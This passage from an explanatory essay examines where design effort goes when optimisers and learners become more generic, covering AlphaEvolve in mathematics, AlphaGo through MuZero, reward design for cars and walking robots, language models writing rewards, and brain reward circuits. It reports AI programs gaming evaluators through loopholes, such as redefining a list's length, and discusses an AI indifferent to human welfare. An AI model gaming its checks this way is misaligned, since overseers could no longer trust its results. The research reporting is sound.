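points, give or take a multiple of *q* log *q*. Without advice, AlphaEvolve found only sets that left out a number of points on the order of *q* log *q*. The researchers then ran the same experiment again and told it that the better size was possible, without explaining how to achieve it. It immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of *q*^(3/2) points, and eventually it matched the known size.

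For *q* = 10,201, which is 101², *q*^(3/2) is about 1,030,000 and *q* log *q* is about 94,000, so ignoring constant factors, the hint led AlphaEvolve to leave out about ten times as many points. The hint was just one formula, and the evaluator scored sets by their size in both experiments. People gave the optimizer extra information beside the objective, as Kim and colleagues did when they explained an image score to a language model, so we would miss this relocated knowledge if we looked only in the evaluator.

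### What users of these systems spend their time on

Later studies give a better idea of how the effort is divided. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (Bérczi, 2026) used AlphaEvolve on a simplified version of an open problem in geometry. Some shapes have singular points, where they cross themselves or come to a sharp tip, and mathematicians try to remove these by repeating an operation called a blow-up. To prove that the process ends, they look for a ranking function, a measure of complexity that keeps falling. Bérczi wanted one that always falls eventually, even if it stays level or rises for a few steps.

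Bérczi wrote a simulator of the process, chose 26 numerical properties of the singularities that a ranking function could use, and assembled a set of test cases. He had to revise this set-up repeatedly over roughly eleven experiments, each lasting between three hours and two days. In the first few runs, AlphaEvolve produced functions that used the number of steps taken so far, which gives no information about the singularity. A later function passed all 71 test cases, but Bérczi then found a counterexample to a conjecture based on it. He extended the set to 100 harder cases and evolved a new function that passed them all.

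According to Bérczi, the most time-consuming part was revising the test cases, properties, scoring and stopping rules until they matched the mathematical goal, and tuning the model took less time. This is good evidence that design effort, measured in hours, moved. We don't know how long it would have taken to find such a function by hand, so this isn't evidence that the total effort stayed the same. Consistent with Bérczi's experience, *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) advises mathematicians to think of the scoring program as "immutable mathematics", meaning that writing the score is part of stating the problem.

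Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, followed 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve for three months. An AI assistant turned a short description of a problem into a starting program and an evaluator, and a second assistant checked the set-up for known loopholes. Getting started became so easy that participants tried ideas they would otherwise have skipped. One said they would never have got anywhere without the assistant.

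Even so, the participants ran more than 2,300 experiments, about 200 each. They often started with short runs, found problems in the set-up, and changed it before starting a run of several days. One program exploited a loophole by defining a new kind of list and changing what its length meant. A participant said "it takes a lot of effort to close the loopholes", and another often found that an apparently successful experiment relied on a cheat.

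Many revisions also aimed to give the search better guidance. One participant wanted to cut every edge of a shape with as few hyperplanes (flat surfaces in many dimensions) as possible. A member of the AlphaEvolve team explained that counting the hyperplanes gave the search no direction, and the participant asked about partial credit for arrangements that nearly work. The participant also pointed out that cutting 99% of the edges can be a very different problem from cutting all of them, which makes partial credit risky. The team member suggested a large penalty for missed edges as a compromise.

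The study comes from AlphaEvolve's developers, and it didn't measure how much time the participants spent or compare them with mathematicians who worked without the system. Some of the 2,300 experiments were also possible only because each now took so little effort, just as people in Tognazzini's example commute farther when roads get faster. So we can't conclude that specification effort per problem rose. But if software like the assistant can draft an evaluator and find its common loopholes, the minimum hours a person needs for a new problem may keep falling, although the mathematicians still had to recognise when the draft didn't express what they wanted.

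How exact the evaluator has to be also depends on the algorithm, in ways that are hard to predict. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) collected 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve on 16 tasks. Ten tasks came from programming contests, where a program gets a public score during development and a final score on hidden tests. For two of the four systems, improvements in the public score failed to carry over to the hidden tests on at least 30% of the contest problems on which each system was scored.

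On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points on the hidden tests, while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610 even though its public score had improved. The public evaluator was therefore misleading for ShinkaEvolve's search but good enough for OpenEvolve's. The comparison covers only 30 pairs of runs and problems, and chance may explain part of such a large difference. But all four systems are generic and work in broadly the same way, so the result supports the claim that how simple or generic an algorithm is has no regular relation to how much work its objective requires.

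## Where did the design effort go in reinforcement learning?

In reinforcement learning, the clearest counterexample to strict conservation is a series of four game-playing programs that DeepMind built between 2016 and 2019. Each program contained less knowledge of its game than the one before, yet none needed a more elaborate reward. However, designers of robots and self-driving cars often use equally generic algorithms and still spend a lot of time adjusting rewards with many terms.

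### From AlphaGo to MuZero

All four programs choose moves with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations of a game and spends most of its time on the promising ones. Neural networks suggest moves to explore and estimate who is likely to win.

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional player at full-sized Go. Training began with a network that learned to predict human moves from 30 million positions from an online Go server. The network received hand-designed features of each position as well as the stones themselves. A faster but less accurate model, based on small patterns of stones, helped judge positions by playing games through to the end. AlphaGo then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. The reward was 0 for every move until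 the end of the game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss.

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues removed the human games, the hand-designed features and the fast playouts. Their program, AlphaGo Zero, started with random moves and received only the recent positions of the stones. Tree search usually finds better moves than the network would choose on its own, so the researchers trained the network to imitate the search and to predict the winner. The improved network made the search stronger, which gave the network better moves to imitate. The reward was still +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

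Human knowledge may even have held the earlier programs back. The researchers trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to imitate human experts. It predicted experts' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero was the stronger player within 24 hours of training. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning algorithm but started from human games and kept the hand-designed features.

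AlphaGo Zero still contained some knowledge specific to Go. Rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference in Go, so the program's designers could turn each training position into eight. This doesn't work in chess, where pawns only move forward. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program that dropped this trick and almost all tuning for individual games. AlphaZero was trained separately on Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), and the only change to the reward was a 0 for draws. In matches of 100 games, it beat a version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 to 40, and beat the champion chess program Stockfish with 28 wins and 72 draws.

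Stockfish, the chess engine compared with AlphaZero, judged positions with a weighted sum of hand-designed features, such as pawn structure and king safety. This sum guided its search much as a shaped reward guides a learner. AlphaZero instead learned to predict the game's final result, so in this case the more generic algorithm had less task knowledge built into its scoring.

AlphaZero still used the rules of the game during its search to work out the position after each move, list the legal moves and recognise the end of a game. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) replaced the rules in all three uses with a model that their program, MuZero, learned from experience. The model only has to predict rewards, good moves and the likely result, not reproduce the board. MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi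 and slightly surpassed it in Go. The same algorithm also learned 57 Atari video games, with the points in each game as the reward, and beat the previous best program on 42 of them.

| Program | What the designers removed | Task knowledge that remained | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | – | Human games, hand-designed features, symmetries, rules | +1 for a win, −1 for a loss |
| AlphaGo Zero | Human games, hand-designed features, fast playouts | Symmetries, rules, the grid of the board | Same |
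| AlphaZero | Symmetries, nearly all tuning for each game | Rules, the grid of the board, an encoding of pieces and moves | Same, with 0 for a draw |
| MuZero | Rules inside the search | Rules in the environment, legal moves in the current position, the encoding of the board | Same for board games, points for Atari |

The knowledge the designers removed doesn't seem to have moved to any of the five places that can hold task knowledge. They took features out of the algorithm and human games out of the data without adding hints to the objective, and AlphaGo Zero trained without human intervention. The environment already contained the rules they took out of MuZero's search, because the games couldn't run without them. So the series is evidence against relocation as well as strict conservation.

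Computation replaced the human knowledge. AlphaZero used 5,000 specialised chips to play 44 million games of chess against itself, and within nine hours it learned openings that people had developed over centuries. Epiplexity is meant to measure this kind of learned structure.

The researchers put a great deal of work into the algorithm. For example, in AlphaGo Zero they merged two networks into one and adopted a newer network design from image recognition. Each change improved the program by about 600 Elo points, enough to win roughly 97% of games against the older version. But these improvements weren't specific to Go, and AlphaZero reused them for chess and shogi. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes AlphaZero as the first program to show that game-playing software can be both general and strong. It isn't clear that the algorithms also became simpler. AlphaGo Zero has fewer parts than AlphaGo,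 but MuZero has to learn a model that AlphaZero didn't need.

### Games come with a definition of success

The rules of a game specify what counts as winning, so DeepMind's researchers had to specify almost nothing. The one small gap in Go was that the usual scoring rules don't give a well-defined score if a game stops before the players have settled the boundaries of their territory. Human players normally settle them before stopping, but a program that starts with random moves may not. For training, the researchers used Tromp-Taylor scoring, which gives a definite result for any final position. The gap resembles the requirement missing from the tests for GenProg's sorting program, but closing it took almost no work because somebody had already written an exact rule.

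Self-play also avoids the bootstrap problem, since even two players who move at random produce a winner and a loser. The opponent then improves at the same rate as the learner. A robot learning to open a door has no such opponent, and if it moves at random, it may never open the door.

The programs could also play millions of games at almost no risk in an exact simulation. A self-driving car can't learn from thousands of real crashes, and a driving simulator has to imitate other drivers, whose behaviour nobody can state as exactly as the rules of chess.

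Strict conservation still fails despite these advantages, because a single counterexample is enough to disprove it. But the advantages make it risky to expect the same savings on tasks where nobody has yet defined success.

### What should a self-driving car want?

Designing a reward for driving requires measurements and trade-offs that chess does not. A good drive gets the passengers to their destination quickly, comfortably and legally, without hurting anyone or using too much fuel. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, point out that a designer has to measure each of these attributes and combine them into one number. Passengers, pedestrians, manufacturers and regulators would also weigh the attributes differently, and their preferences vary between regions.

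Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and judged that 13 shaped their rewards and another two arguably did. The shaping encouraged cars to stay near the centre of the lane, steer straight or avoid changing lanes, which is good driving in most situations but not all. A penalty for changing lanes, for instance, discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. They advise designers to specify how to measure outcomes instead of how to achieve them, and to keep any shaping separate from the true reward.

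One of their checks is to calculate how much risk a reward makes worthwhile. Suppose a car earns 10 points for completing a trip, loses 100 for crashing and gets 0 for staying parked. If it crashes with probability *p*, driving and parking have the same expected score when

$$10(1 - p) - 100p = 0, \quad \text{so} \quad p = \frac{1}{11}$$

A car that crashes on one trip in twelve scores better than one that never drives. The crash penalty would have to be about 10 million points for the break-even rate to be one crash in a million trips. The designer only has to change one number, but the original value makes the break-even rate about 90,000 times too high.

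The corrected penalty could make learning harder. An untrained car crashes often, so with a penalty of 10 million points it may quickly learn to stay parked and never learn to drive. A designer who sees this will be tempted to reduce the penalty or add points for moving forward. The car may then learn faster, but its reward no longer expresses what the designer wants.

Most designers seem to settle such conflicts by trial and error. Knox and colleagues could establish how the designers chose the reward in eight of the papers, and all eight used trial and error. Booth and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, and 92% said they had used trial and error for their most recent reward.

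In computational experiments, Booth and colleagues confirmed that designers can overfit a reward to a particular learning algorithm and its settings, so that it works well for that learner but worse for another. They found the same problem when they watched experts design rewards. Changing the algorithm can therefore create new specification work, because the designer may have to tune the reward again. This could happen whether the new algorithm is simpler or more complicated.

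The experts also tended to judge each action in each state separately, whereas the algorithm maximises the total reward. For example, suppose a robot gets 0 points per step far from a door, 1 point per step next to it, and 10 points for going through, which ends the episode. The scores are in a sensible order, but over 100 steps a robot that waits beside the door can earn nearly 100 points, far more than one that goes straight through.

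### Nine terms for a walking robot

Rewards for walking robots often combine many terms too. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained a four-legged robot to walk and turn at commanded speeds. They simulated thousands of copies of the robot at once, then used the policy on a real one. Their reward was a weighted sum of nine terms.

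| Term | Effect on the reward | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the commanded walking velocity | Raises it | States the goal |
| Matching the commanded turning speed | Raises it | States the goal |
| Moving the body up and down | Lowers it | Keeps the body steady |
| Rolling and pitching | Lowers it | Keeps the body steady |
| Fast or abrupt joint movements | Lowers it | Makes the motion smoother |
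| High joint torques | Lowers it | Limits effort and strain |
| Sudden changes in commands to the joints | Lowers it | Makes the motion smoother |
| Knocking the legs against something | Lowers it | Avoids damage |
| Keeping each foot in the air for longer | Raises it | Encourages longer steps |

Only two terms state what the robot should do when it receives a command. The other seven mostly concern how it should move, which a reward for chess doesn't need to specify. Some of these seven also matter in their own right, because high torques and hard impacts can damage a real robot.

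Multiplying all nine weights by the same positive number doesn't change which behaviour is best, so the designer has eight weights to choose. With three plausible values for each, there are 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations, and specifying one takes about 13 bits. Training on rough terrain took Rudin and colleagues about 20 minutes, so testing every combination on one machine would take 91 days, compared with 18 years if each run took a day. Designers don't test every combination, but faster training shortens each trial, so it can reduce the hours spent on specification even if the final reward function is just as long.

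### Let the terrain do the teaching

*Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (Heess et al., 2017) got complicated movement from a much simpler reward. It trained simulated bodies, including a humanoid and a four-legged one, to cover ground as fast as possible, with a reward mainly for forward progress and small additional terms such as a penalty for using a lot of force. The reward didn't specify jumping or crouching, but the courses had hurdles, gaps, walls and uneven ground. The bodies learned to run, jump, crouch and turn because they couldn't make progress otherwise.

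The researchers also found that the bodies learned faster when the obstacles gradually became harder. On flat ground, a body can collect the same reward with a gait that would fail if it met a hurdle. Varied terrain rules out such fragile gaits, so a designer doesn't have to anticipate them and write a penalty for each one.

This is a good example of relocation, because the researchers put into the environment what others might have put into the reward. It would be hard to show that the amount of work stayed the same, though. A program that generates hurdles can produce any number of courses for any body, whereas hints about how to jump might have to differ between a humanoid and a four-legged robot.

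The method works best when the designer doesn't care how the robot moves. The simulated humanoid ran with its arms flailing, which hardly hindered it and broke nothing. A company selling the robot would probably want a calmer gait, and training with hurdles alone wouldn't produce one. The company would have to add penalties like those of Rudin and colleagues or supply examples of natural movement.

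### Can a language model write the reward?

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang et al., 2023) handed much of the trial and error of writing reward functions to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading language model at the time. The system gives the model a description of the task and the source code of the simulated environment. The model writes 16 candidate reward functions, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy with each. The system measures how well each policy does the task, keeps the reward that produced the best one, and gives the model a summary of how the values of that reward's terms changed during training. The model uses this feedback to write the next 16 candidates. Five rounds produce 80 candidates in all.

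Eureka's rewards outperformed human experts' rewards on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. These results are now mainly of historical interest, since both language models and the methods for searching with them have improved. But they showed that people don't need to write a detailed reward, even for difficult control tasks.

More recent systems search for reward functions more systematically. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses Monte Carlo tree search, the method AlphaGo uses to choose moves, to decide which reward function to revise next. The language model can change the terms of a reward or only its weights, combine it with successful ones, review all the revisions that led to it, or try a completely different one. On 17 simulated tasks of walking and handling objects, RF-Agent produced better rewards than earlier methods, including Eureka.

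The search for a reward can be hard to start on difficult tasks, because the first candidates may all produce policies that score close to zero. Gao and colleagues therefore ask the language model to describe how an expert would do the task and to estimate how likely each reward is to produce that behaviour. This uses the model's general knowledge to compare rewards while their task scores are still too similar to rank them.

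Human knowledge can still help. *STRIDE* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used a similar loop to teach simulated humanoid robots to sprint. Its success rates over three rounds were 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. When a person supplied the initial reward, the success rate was 0.7 in every round. The rates without human help vary too much for a precise comparison, but starting with a person's reward seems to have helped more than two rounds of automatic revision.

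### The success measure that remains

All these systems need a person to specify a measure of success, which plays the same role as the designer's own measure in the optimal reward problem. The language model searches for a reward leading to behaviour that scores well on this measure.

For many tasks, the success measure is far shorter than the reward. If a robot arm has to open a drawer, the measure can be a single check that the drawer has opened far enough. A reward the arm can learn from might need terms for bringing the hand close to the handle, turning it to the right angle, placing fingers on both sides, pulling, and not wasting effort, and each term needs a weight. The reward might therefore take a dozen lines of code, while the measure takes one. With a system like Eureka, a person only has to write that one line.

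The same algorithm trains the arm whether a person or a language model writes the reward, and the reward is equally complex. People have to specify less when the model writes it, because the model already has general knowledge of robots and programming, and a computer can test dozens of candidate rewards. Some of the work has moved into pretraining the model, but the same model can write rewards for thousands of other tasks, so the work per task falls.

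This saving depends on having a short measure of success. Wu and colleagues evaluated sprinting by qualities such as speed, stability and energy efficiency. Somebody has to decide how much speed is worth a given loss of stability, which is the kind of decision designers used to make when they set the reward's weights. For driving, Knox and colleagues had found no research on measuring how well a reward matches the interests of the people it affects. A language model could easily write 80 rewards for a self-driving car, but choosing the best one would require the same judgement that makes driving rewards hard to write.

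Gupta and colleagues offer another way to save effort on hints. The designer supplies a simple primary reward *r_p*, such as a point for reaching the goal, and an auxiliary reward *r_aux* with possibly unreliable advice. A second optimisation process then blends them, for example as

$$r(s, a) = f(s, a) + \phi_2\, r_p(s, a) + \phi_3\, r_{aux}(s, a)$$

The process adjusts the function *f* and the two weights so that a learner trained on the blend does well by the primary reward alone. If the advice is harmful, it can reduce *φ*₃ to zero. It also favours rewards that let a learner do well without looking far ahead, because those give the most immediate guidance. Gupta and colleagues prove that a suitable blend can correct a bias in a common policy gradient method, so the reward can compensate for a flaw in the algorithm without anyone designing the correction by hand.

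This means the advice doesn't have to be as exact, but the primary reward still has to be right. If the designer gives a point for touching the goal when the robot should stop there, no blend will fix the mistake, because the process scores every blend using that same reward.

### Learning the algorithm instead

Computers can also design the learning algorithm. Its central part is the update rule, which determines how a policy changes in response to experience. Researchers have usually designed such rules by hand, but *Discovering State-of-the-Art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar et al., 2025) used a neural network as the rule. The team trained many agents in many environments and adjusted the rule so that agents using it would collect more reward. The resulting rule did better on Atari games than any existing one and beat several leading algorithms on benchmarks not used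 to discover it.

A handwritten update rule might fit on a few lines, whereas a neural network has many parameters. The algorithm therefore became both much longer and more generic, while requiring less design by hand. The rewards in the new environments did not have to become more elaborate, and could not become simpler, because they were the scores that came with the games. This is hard to reconcile with any fixed tradeoff between the complexity of an algorithm and that of its objective.

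Some of the design work moved to the environments, since the researchers had to choose a set varied enough to produce a rule that works elsewhere. But they could choose from games that other people had made, each with its own definition of success, so the discovered rule doesn't reduce the work of defining success for a car.

### From objectives to weights

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) sets out a procedure for defining success, meant for people without expertise in reinforcement learning. The designer lists objectives and keeps asking why each one matters. For a car, "avoid tolls" and "take fuel-efficient routes" are both ways to minimise cost. The designer then finds something measurable for each fundamental objective, such as the cost of a trip in dollars, and an algorithm selects an inexpensive set of these variables for the reward. Finally, a person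 sets the weights by comparing pairs of imaginary trips.

Suppose the reward depends only on time and money. One trip takes 20 minutes and costs $15, and another takes 30 minutes and costs $10. Someone who prefers the faster trip values ten minutes at more than $5, so a minute is worth more than 50 cents to them. The next question can test a higher price. In general, if *w* is the list of weights and *x* and *y* are the lists of measurements for the preferred trip and the other one, each answer gives the condition

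$$w \cdot (x - y) \ge 0$$

The algorithm chooses its questions so that every answer rules out a large share of the remaining weights. If each answer ruled out half, 13 answers would be enough to choose one of the walking robot's 6,561 combinations of weights. Answering them could take a few minutes, compared with 91 days of training runs. The number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of terms, and each extra digit of precision in the weights adds about the same number of questions.

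Shi and Knox haven't tested the framework in experiments, and it assumes that people answer consistently and that a weighted sum can express what they want. It also uses comparisons between trips to set weights that match a person's preferences, rather than weights that make learning easier. A reward that matches those preferences exactly may still give a learner too little guidance, so Shi and Knox let designers add shaping terms afterwards.

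Selecting variables could also cause trouble, because the algorithm may replace an outcome with its causes to reduce measurement. For example, if speed and route determine how long a trip takes, it may use them in place of the trip's duration. The designer can then be back to rewarding ways of driving instead of results, which Knox and colleagues had warned against.

Most of the difficulty remains in choosing what to measure. One of Shi and Knox's examples uses peak acceleration or jerk (how quickly acceleration changes) as a measurable stand-in for collisions. Both would barely change if a car slowly rolled over someone's foot. A person has to notice this and add another variable, because the later steps can only select and weigh variables that have already been listed.

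## Do brains pair a simple learner with a complex reward?

Brains may be the best natural example of a generic learner with an elaborate reward, although it isn't certain that the learner is generic or that the reward is elaborate. Even if both are true, brains give little support to the idea that specification effort is strictly conserved, because the learner doesn't seem to have become simpler as the reward became more elaborate, and a brain may learn much of its reward from experience.

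### Two systems in one brain

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, mainly the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum, is of little use at birth and improves throughout life. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly innate. It regulates drives such as hunger, controls reflexes and sends training signals to the learning subsystem. Marblestone argues in Asterisk that the learning subsystem has much the same structure in squirrels and humans. Squirrels learn to bury nuts and humans learn to deceive each other because their steering subsystems reward different things.

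According to Marblestone, a brain that rewarded only survival and reproduction would give its reward signal far too late to guide learning. Animals instead find food, warmth, play and exploration rewarding. This resembles the optimal reward problem of Singh and colleagues, with reproduction as the measure of success instead of one chosen by a designer.

Such hints can fail when the environment changes. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) gives the example of caribou, which time their migration by day length. The plants they eat grow according to temperature, so climate change has shifted when the plants grow, but not when the caribou migrate.

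### How a fixed circuit could reward an idea

An innate reward for warmth needs only a temperature sensor. It is harder to explain why someone feels ashamed of making a mistake in front of a respected scientist. Genes can't refer to scientists, and nothing determines in advance which neurons will represent them.

Byrnes proposes that the brain solves this problem with learned predictors, which he calls thought assessors. Marblestone and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel discuss the example of spiders in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. The superior colliculus, a mostly innate visual area in the brainstem, can detect something small and dark skittering towards the body, and a fixed circuit then triggers a flinch. A thought assessor receives signals from many neurons in the learning subsystem and learns to predict the flinch just before it happens.

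Byrnes's theory doesn't depend on a particular learning rule, but a standard one shows how this could work. Let the prediction *ŷ* be a weighted sum of the input neurons' activities *xᵢ*. After each event, every weight changes by

$$\Delta w_i = \eta\,(y - \hat{y})\,x_i$$

where *y* is 1 if the animal flinched and 0 if it didn't, and *η* sets the speed of learning. Suppose that *η* is 1/2 and that only one input is active, a neuron that represents spiders, with an activity of 1. Over three frightening encounters, its weight rises from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. The same neuron can then trigger the predictor when someone says "there's a spider on your back", even though the superior colliculus has detected nothing.

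The steering subsystem can use this prediction when it calculates the reward. Without the prediction, the punishment would stop once the spider was out of sight, and the animal might learn to close its eyes around spiders. The fixed circuits also need a rule for when to accept the prediction. If they treated every unseen spider as a false alarm, *y* would be 0 and each alarm would halve the weight. In Byrnes's model, they therefore sometimes accept the prediction as the true signal and sometimes override it.

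If this is right, an adult's reward function is much more complicated than the part that genes specify. The genes provide a detector, a reflex and a predictor, while the person learns the concept of a spider from experience. An objective can therefore become very complex without an equally long specification.

Birdsong is one of the best-understood cases of a reward that depends on something learned. A young songbird memorises the song of an older bird, its tutor, then practises thousands of times while its brain compares each attempt with the memory. Marblestone says that dopamine neurons, which carry the reward signal, respond to whether a note is closer to or further from the tutor's version. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals, so it performs the song without adjusting it. The genes only have to make the bird copy a tutor, which supplies the song.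 Marblestone thinks the bird's brain first builds something like a thought assessor to make the comparison. The dopamine responses show that a reward can depend on a memory, but mechanisms other than a thought assessor could also produce them.

### What a count of cell types can show

Much of the anatomical evidence comes from surveys of the mouse brain. *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain* (Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues, 2023) measured gene activity in 4.39 million cell nuclei from 92 locations in the brains of 55 mice. An algorithm grouped similar nuclei and kept dividing the groups as long as at least three marker genes distinguished them. This produced 4,998 cell types, 97% of them neuronal.

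The researchers then located many of these types on slices of another mouse's brain and counted how many were needed to cover 95% of the mapped positions in each region. The midbrain was the most diverse, followed by the hypothalamus, the pons and the medulla. The midbrain, pons and medulla make up the brainstem, so all four regions belong to Byrnes's steering subsystem.

Chen and Macosko, who worked on this survey, interpret the pattern in Byrnes's terms. They argue that learning regions grow by repeating a few modules, just as a programmer can add layers to a network with hardly any extra code. Steering regions instead contain many special-purpose circuits. When Patel asked why each reward would need its own cell type, Marblestone answered that innate circuits need a genetic way to determine which neurons connect. Most likely, different cell types carry different proteins as labels.

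This suggests a rough link between the number of cell types and description length. With *n* types there are *n*² ordered pairs, so a table of which types connect to which takes *n*² bits, or 10,000 bits for 100 types and a million for 1,000. These are upper limits for the table, since a short rule could generate it if the connections follow a pattern.

The count also includes a lot of circuitry unrelated to reward. Chen and Macosko point out that steering regions control breathing and swallowing, and that swallowing alone requires precise timing of dozens of muscles. A brainstem could therefore have thousands of cell types and still calculate a simple reward. Experiments on particular cells are better evidence of the reward's complexity. According to Chen and Macosko, stimulating specific groups of cells in rodents has produced thirst, itch, nausea and even the experience of social isolation.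 So there are many separate drives, though nobody has a full list or knows how the brain combines them.

The number of cell types depends on how finely researchers divide them. In *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023) found 5,322 types in the mouse brain, but only 338 at a coarser level of the same classification. The lower part of the brain had many closely related types, whereas the upper part had fewer types that differed greatly. A simple count gives two nearly identical types as much weight as two very different ones.

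The cortex is not simple either. *A molecularly defined and spatially resolved cell atlas* cites a survey that found about 100 distinct cell populations in the mouse's primary motor cortex alone. The cortex may still be generic, in that similar circuits handle faces, music and language.

Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the mushroom body, where the fly learns associations. Marblestone takes this as a sign that even small brains have many specialised training signals. The separate destinations make this more convincing than the count alone would, because the number of neuron types is a poor measure of how complex an animal's rewards are. Langlieb and colleagues found only 13 dopamine-producing types in the mouse, whose rewards are presumably no simpler than a fly's. A single signal can carry the result of a long calculation,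 just as the walking robot's reward combined nine terms into one number.

The hypothesis is about what happens when a learner becomes simpler, which a survey of one species can't show. But Chen and Macosko claim that learning regions have kept similar numbers of cell types during evolution, while steering regions such as the midbrain have continued to gain new ones. If cell types measure design at all, the total has increased, whereas under strict conservation the learning regions would have lost as much as the steering regions gained.

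### Innate wiring instead of rewards

Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, argues instead that most animal behaviour is encoded in the genome and doesn't come from clever learning. Animals are born with highly structured brain connections, which also let them learn very quickly. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, point to spiders that can build webs and monkeys that fear snakes soon after birth. *Complex computation from developmental priors* gives the example of newly hatched turtles that head for the sea.

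The genome is too small to list every connection in the brain. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, so naming the target of one connection takes about 36 bits, and a trillion connections would take 36 trillion bits. The human genome has about three billion letters of two bits each, so it holds about six billion bits, or 1/6,000 of what the list would need. Zador calls this the genomic bottleneck and concludes that the genome must contain a compressed description of the wiring. Shuvaev and colleagues, who include Zador, use artificial networks to study how a simple genome could produce complex circuits.

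A compact set of rewards would also fit in the genome, so genome size doesn't favour either view. Patel imagines a reward function of a thousand lines of code. At 50 characters per line, that is 400,000 bits, a tiny fraction of the genome, although cells need much of it for other purposes.

Byrnes also accepts that many behaviours are innate, but assigns them to the steering subsystem. A turtle's first walk to the sea is therefore compatible with both views. The views differ on whether the cortex starts life with useful knowledge. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes lists people who would probably say it does, including the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker. Others compare evolution with pretraining, which gives a network useful skills before it learns a new task. Marblestone told Patel that nobody knows whether the cortex has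 a universal learning algorithm.

If Zador is right, most of the task knowledge is in the policy's initial wiring, and much less is in the objective. Brains would still be evidence for the floor, since useful behaviour depends on information that evolution has accumulated, but they would no longer be a good example of knowledge moving from the learner into the reward.

Neuroscientists also disagree about whether to call the brain a reinforcement learner. Byrnes uses the term broadly, for any system that tends to repeat actions with good results and avoid those with bad ones. Even headless cockroaches qualify by that standard, because they can learn to hold up a leg to avoid an electric shock. A neuroscientist debating Byrnes objected that the term suggests a reward that comes from the environment and an animal that maximises a discounted sum of future rewards.

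The answer depends partly on how much of the brain's learning relies on reward. Marblestone raises the possibility that the cortex is a general prediction engine, which learns to predict any part of its input from any other part. That objective can be specified very briefly and could be the same in every species. If most of the brain's learning comes from it, elaborate rewards may contribute little to what an animal knows, even if they largely determine how it uses that knowledge.

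### Byrnes's case for reward function design

Byrnes studies the brain to make future AI safe. He expects artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human abilities) to use brain-like reinforcement learning, and its source code to have a place where programmers can put any reward they like. The reward would be a small part of the code but have a very large effect. For example, if AlphaZero received +1 for losing and −1 for winning, it would become extremely good at losing.

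Byrnes complains that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably spend only a few paragraphs on what the reward should be. He calls for a research field of reward function design that draws on both AI and the study of human social instincts. Marblestone acknowledges, however, that Byrnes's model of the brain has little relevance to AI safety if large language models can reach general intelligence.

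Marblestone and Byrnes differ somewhat on what a complicated reward is for. Marblestone suspects that specialised rewards help explain how people learn so much from so little data. Byrnes thinks a fairly simple reward, perhaps curiosity and a drive to pay attention to people and language, might be enough to make an AI very capable. He thinks such an AI would be indifferent to human welfare, and that the hard part is finding a reward that makes it care about people, whether or not anyone can write human values down in full. On this view, how complicated the reward has to be depends on what people want from the learner rather than on how simple the learner is. That fits conservation less well than it fits the claim that the two have no regular relation.

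Byrnes contrasted a person, who can learn to drive in about 30 hours, with companies that spent 15 years and billions of dollars teaching an AI to drive. A reader replied that new drivers have years of experience of seeing and moving, and that people have spent over a century redesigning roads, signs and cars for human drivers. On this view, much of the task knowledge is in earlier learning and in the environment. Byrnes answered that he had never meant to credit the difference to better human reward functions.

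The same reader doubted that reward design could be enough, even in principle. The reader argued that a very capable system will tend towards extreme solutions if it heavily optimises a single number in an open-ended environment. No single reward, however well designed, therefore looks stable on its own. Designers would also have to work on pretraining, limits on what the system can do, multiple objectives and ways to inspect its reasoning.

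This argument relies on general tendencies and is not a proof, and Byrnes can point out that human rewards often produce compassion. But even with only a limited ability to optimise their rewards, people have learned, as Chen and Macosko note, to satisfy an evolved drive for nutrition with refined sugar.

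## Where does the effort go when language models are trained with simple algorithms?

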